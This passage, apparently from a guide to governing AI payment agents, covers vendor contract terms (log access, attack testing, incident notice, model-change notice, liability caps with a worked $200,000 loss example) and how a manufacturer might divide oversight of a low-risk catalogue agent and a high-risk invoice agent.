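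British and American supervisors both leave responsibility with the bank. Neither requires a bank to buy its monitor from an independent supplier, but a bank that relied only on its provider's assurances would have trouble defending itself to either.

### The contract terms that decide who can oversee

A company can test and question its vendor only as far as the contract allows. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) suggests that banks consider adding AI-specific terms to existing contracts, on matters such as audit rights, incident notices and liability. The manufacturer would want similar terms.

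Access to logs matters most, because nearly every other right depends on it. OpenAI says each Presence customer's contract and documents determine what the system records, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. The manufacturer should settle these points before signing. It needs the instructions, tool calls, approvals and model version for every payment, in a form it can copy to its own systems. If the logs are deleted after thirty days, they won't help when a supplier complains about a missing payment after sixty. If the provider won't share the full chain of thought, the contract could require the provider to preserve it after a serious loss and show it to an investigator both sides accept.

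The right to test should cover attacks as well as ordinary use. If the manufacturer sends the agent 200 forged invoices, the provider's security software might treat the manufacturer as a fraudster and suspend its account, so the contract should say how to arrange such tests. Criminals could learn from a detailed public report which forgeries work. A reasonable compromise would let the manufacturer share results immediately with its auditor, insurer and regulator, and publish them after the vendor has had time to fix the fault.

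The contract should require the vendor to report incidents within a fixed time of suspecting a problem. If the deadline runs only from confirmation, the vendor can take weeks to confirm, and the delays in 2026 show why that matters. The vendor should also have to report failures at other customers that could affect the manufacturer's agent, without naming those customers.

Customers also need notice when the model changes. OpenAI says the set-up of models behind a Presence agent may change as the work evolves. *Beyond the Black Box*, from IBM Promontory, which sells consulting to banks, recommends contractual duties tied to model updates, with compatibility tests and monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer would want enough notice to test the new version on its forged invoices, and the option to keep the old one for a while if the results are worse. An urgent security fix is a fair exception,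 because waiting could leave every customer exposed.

Providers already do some of this for customers who rent a model directly. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered dated versions of their models that were meant to stay the same until the provider retired them. Anthropic also promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. But a vendor that sells a finished agent can also rewrite the agent's instructions or tools, and customers won't learn of those changes from a notice about the model.

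If the manufacturer wants an outside monitor, its contract with the vendor has to let it send the agent's records to another company. A clause that treats those records as the vendor's trade secrets could prevent this even if the software allows it. The vendor also has a reasonable concern that a monitor could make the agent look slow by holding up genuine payments. The two sides can agree that the vendor isn't responsible for delays the monitor causes.

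A monitor's supplier should also read the model provider's rules on using model output. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 standard business terms both restricted using output to build competing AI models. Reading an agent's actions to block bad ones is plainly different, but a supplier that trains its own model on records of those actions should get written permission.

The same 2025 terms made customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suited their purpose, including whether a person should review it. Although providers sell tools for overseeing agents, their standard contracts left the final check to the customer. A Presence contract may divide the work differently, since OpenAI sets its service commitments separately for each deployment. If the manufacturer is relying on the provider to check payments, the contract should include that duty.

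The contract's exit terms determine whether the manufacturer can act on what its oversight finds. It needs the right to take its policies, test cases and logs when it leaves, and to keep the old agent running while it tests a replacement. It should also have access to old records after the contract ends, because a payment dispute may start a year later.

A small company may not be able to negotiate any of this with OpenAI or Anthropic, but it can still compare vendors' standard terms. It can also use its accounting system to keep its own record of every payment without anyone's permission.

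### A $200,000 mistake

Suppose the invoice agent pays $200,000 for a packing machine to a fraudster's account, and the money is gone. The manufacturer pays $5,000 a month for the agent, which it rents from a model provider, and $2,000 a month for an independent monitor. Each contract limits the supplier's liability to the fees of the previous twelve months, as the 2025 standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic broadly did. The provider would therefore owe at most $60,000 and the monitor's supplier at most $24,000:

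Left with the manufacturer = $200,000 − $60,000 − $24,000 = $116,000

The manufacturer loses at least $116,000 even if both suppliers pay in full, and they may well pay less. The manufacturer would have to show that each supplier broke a promise in its contract, and suppliers are more likely to promise that the software works as described than that it never pays a forged invoice. The provider might reply that the manufacturer should have reviewed such a large payment. An earlier claim in the same year may also have used up part of the cap.

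If the manufacturer had a 50% chance of collecting the full $60,000 and a 25% chance of collecting the full $24,000, it would recover $36,000 on average. That would leave it with a loss of $164,000 before paying its lawyers.

Raising the two caps to three times the annual fees would bring their total to $252,000, enough in principle to cover the whole loss. Providers have a good reason to resist higher caps, apart from wanting to avoid blame. If one fault in a model led to the same loss at 1,000 customers, the total would be $200 million. Customers would also pay for higher caps through higher prices.

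A low cap weakens the provider's incentive to take care, because under the contract a $200,000 mistake costs it no more than a $60,000 one. The manufacturer bears everything above the caps, so it has the strongest financial reason to prevent large losses. This supports putting the deployer in charge of limits.

Insurance might cover the rest, but American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) reports that standard policies leave significant gaps, so the manufacturer should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a payment that an AI agent made with a valid login. The article also cites a report by MIT and Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure matters less to the manufacturer, and it makes the growth look more dramatic than it was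 because the number of lawsuits was presumably tiny at the start.

An approval threshold and a phone call to the supplier would have been cheaper than any of this, and would have given the manufacturer a good chance of keeping all $200,000.

### Who should do what

The OCC's four risk tiers are a reasonable starting point for dividing up the work. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 4, the lowest, covers human-controlled uses that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, the highest, covers systems that act with significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances.

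The manufacturer might have an agent near each end of this scale. One drafts descriptions for the company's public catalogue and saves them in a folder, where an employee edits them before they go online. The other is the invoice agent, which can send payments.

| Job | Catalogue agent (low risk) | Invoice agent (high risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Operates it | The marketing team | Accounts payable, with one named manager responsible |
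| Limits it | The marketing manager, who gives it access only to the catalogue folder | Finance proposes the limits, the risk department approves them and the accounting system enforces them |
| Monitors it | The employee who edits the drafts, helped by the provider's built-in checks | A monitor that can hold payments and alerts the risk department, while the provider watches for patterns across customers |
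| Investigates mistakes | The marketing manager, who contacts the vendor if a fault keeps recurring | The risk department, with records that the vendor and model provider must supply, and an outsider for large or disputed losses |
| Audits it | Internal audit, as part of its normal review of the company's software | Internal audit samples payments every quarter, and an outside auditor tests the controls every year |

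An independent monitor would be a waste of money for the catalogue agent, because the agent's worst likely mistake is a wrong measurement, which the editor can correct. The manufacturer would have to reconsider the whole column if it later let the agent publish without an editor or gave the agent access to customers' orders.

The manufacturer has good reason to buy the invoice agent's monitor from a company that doesn't sell the agent, mainly so that someone other than the seller counts the agent's failures. But it should choose the monitor by how well it does on the manufacturer's own forged invoices, because a monitor from another company may still make the same mistakes as the agent. In a small firm, the owner can do the risk department's job and an outside accountant can do the audit, as long as the person who runs the agent does neither.

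A vendor that wants to sell an agent for payments should be ready to supply the following evidence before the manufacturer signs:

- A complete log of one test payment, from the arrival of the invoice to the instruction to the bank, showing what the customer can see and export.
- The share of forged invoices that the agent paid and the share of genuine ones that it held, with the number tested, the date and the exact version. If the vendor also supplies the monitor, it should give the same figures for the monitor when it checks that agent's own actions.
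- The names of the companies whose models and services the agent depends on, and what happened at the last major update.
- A list of past incidents, including how the vendor found each one and how long it took to tell customers.
- The full reports of any outside audits, including which products they covered and what they left to the customer.
- A demonstration that the customer can stop the agent halfway through a batch of payments and work out which ones have gone.
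- The liability cap in dollars, and proof of insurance that would pay up to it.

For the catalogue agent, a description of how the vendor handles data and a recent security report would be enough.
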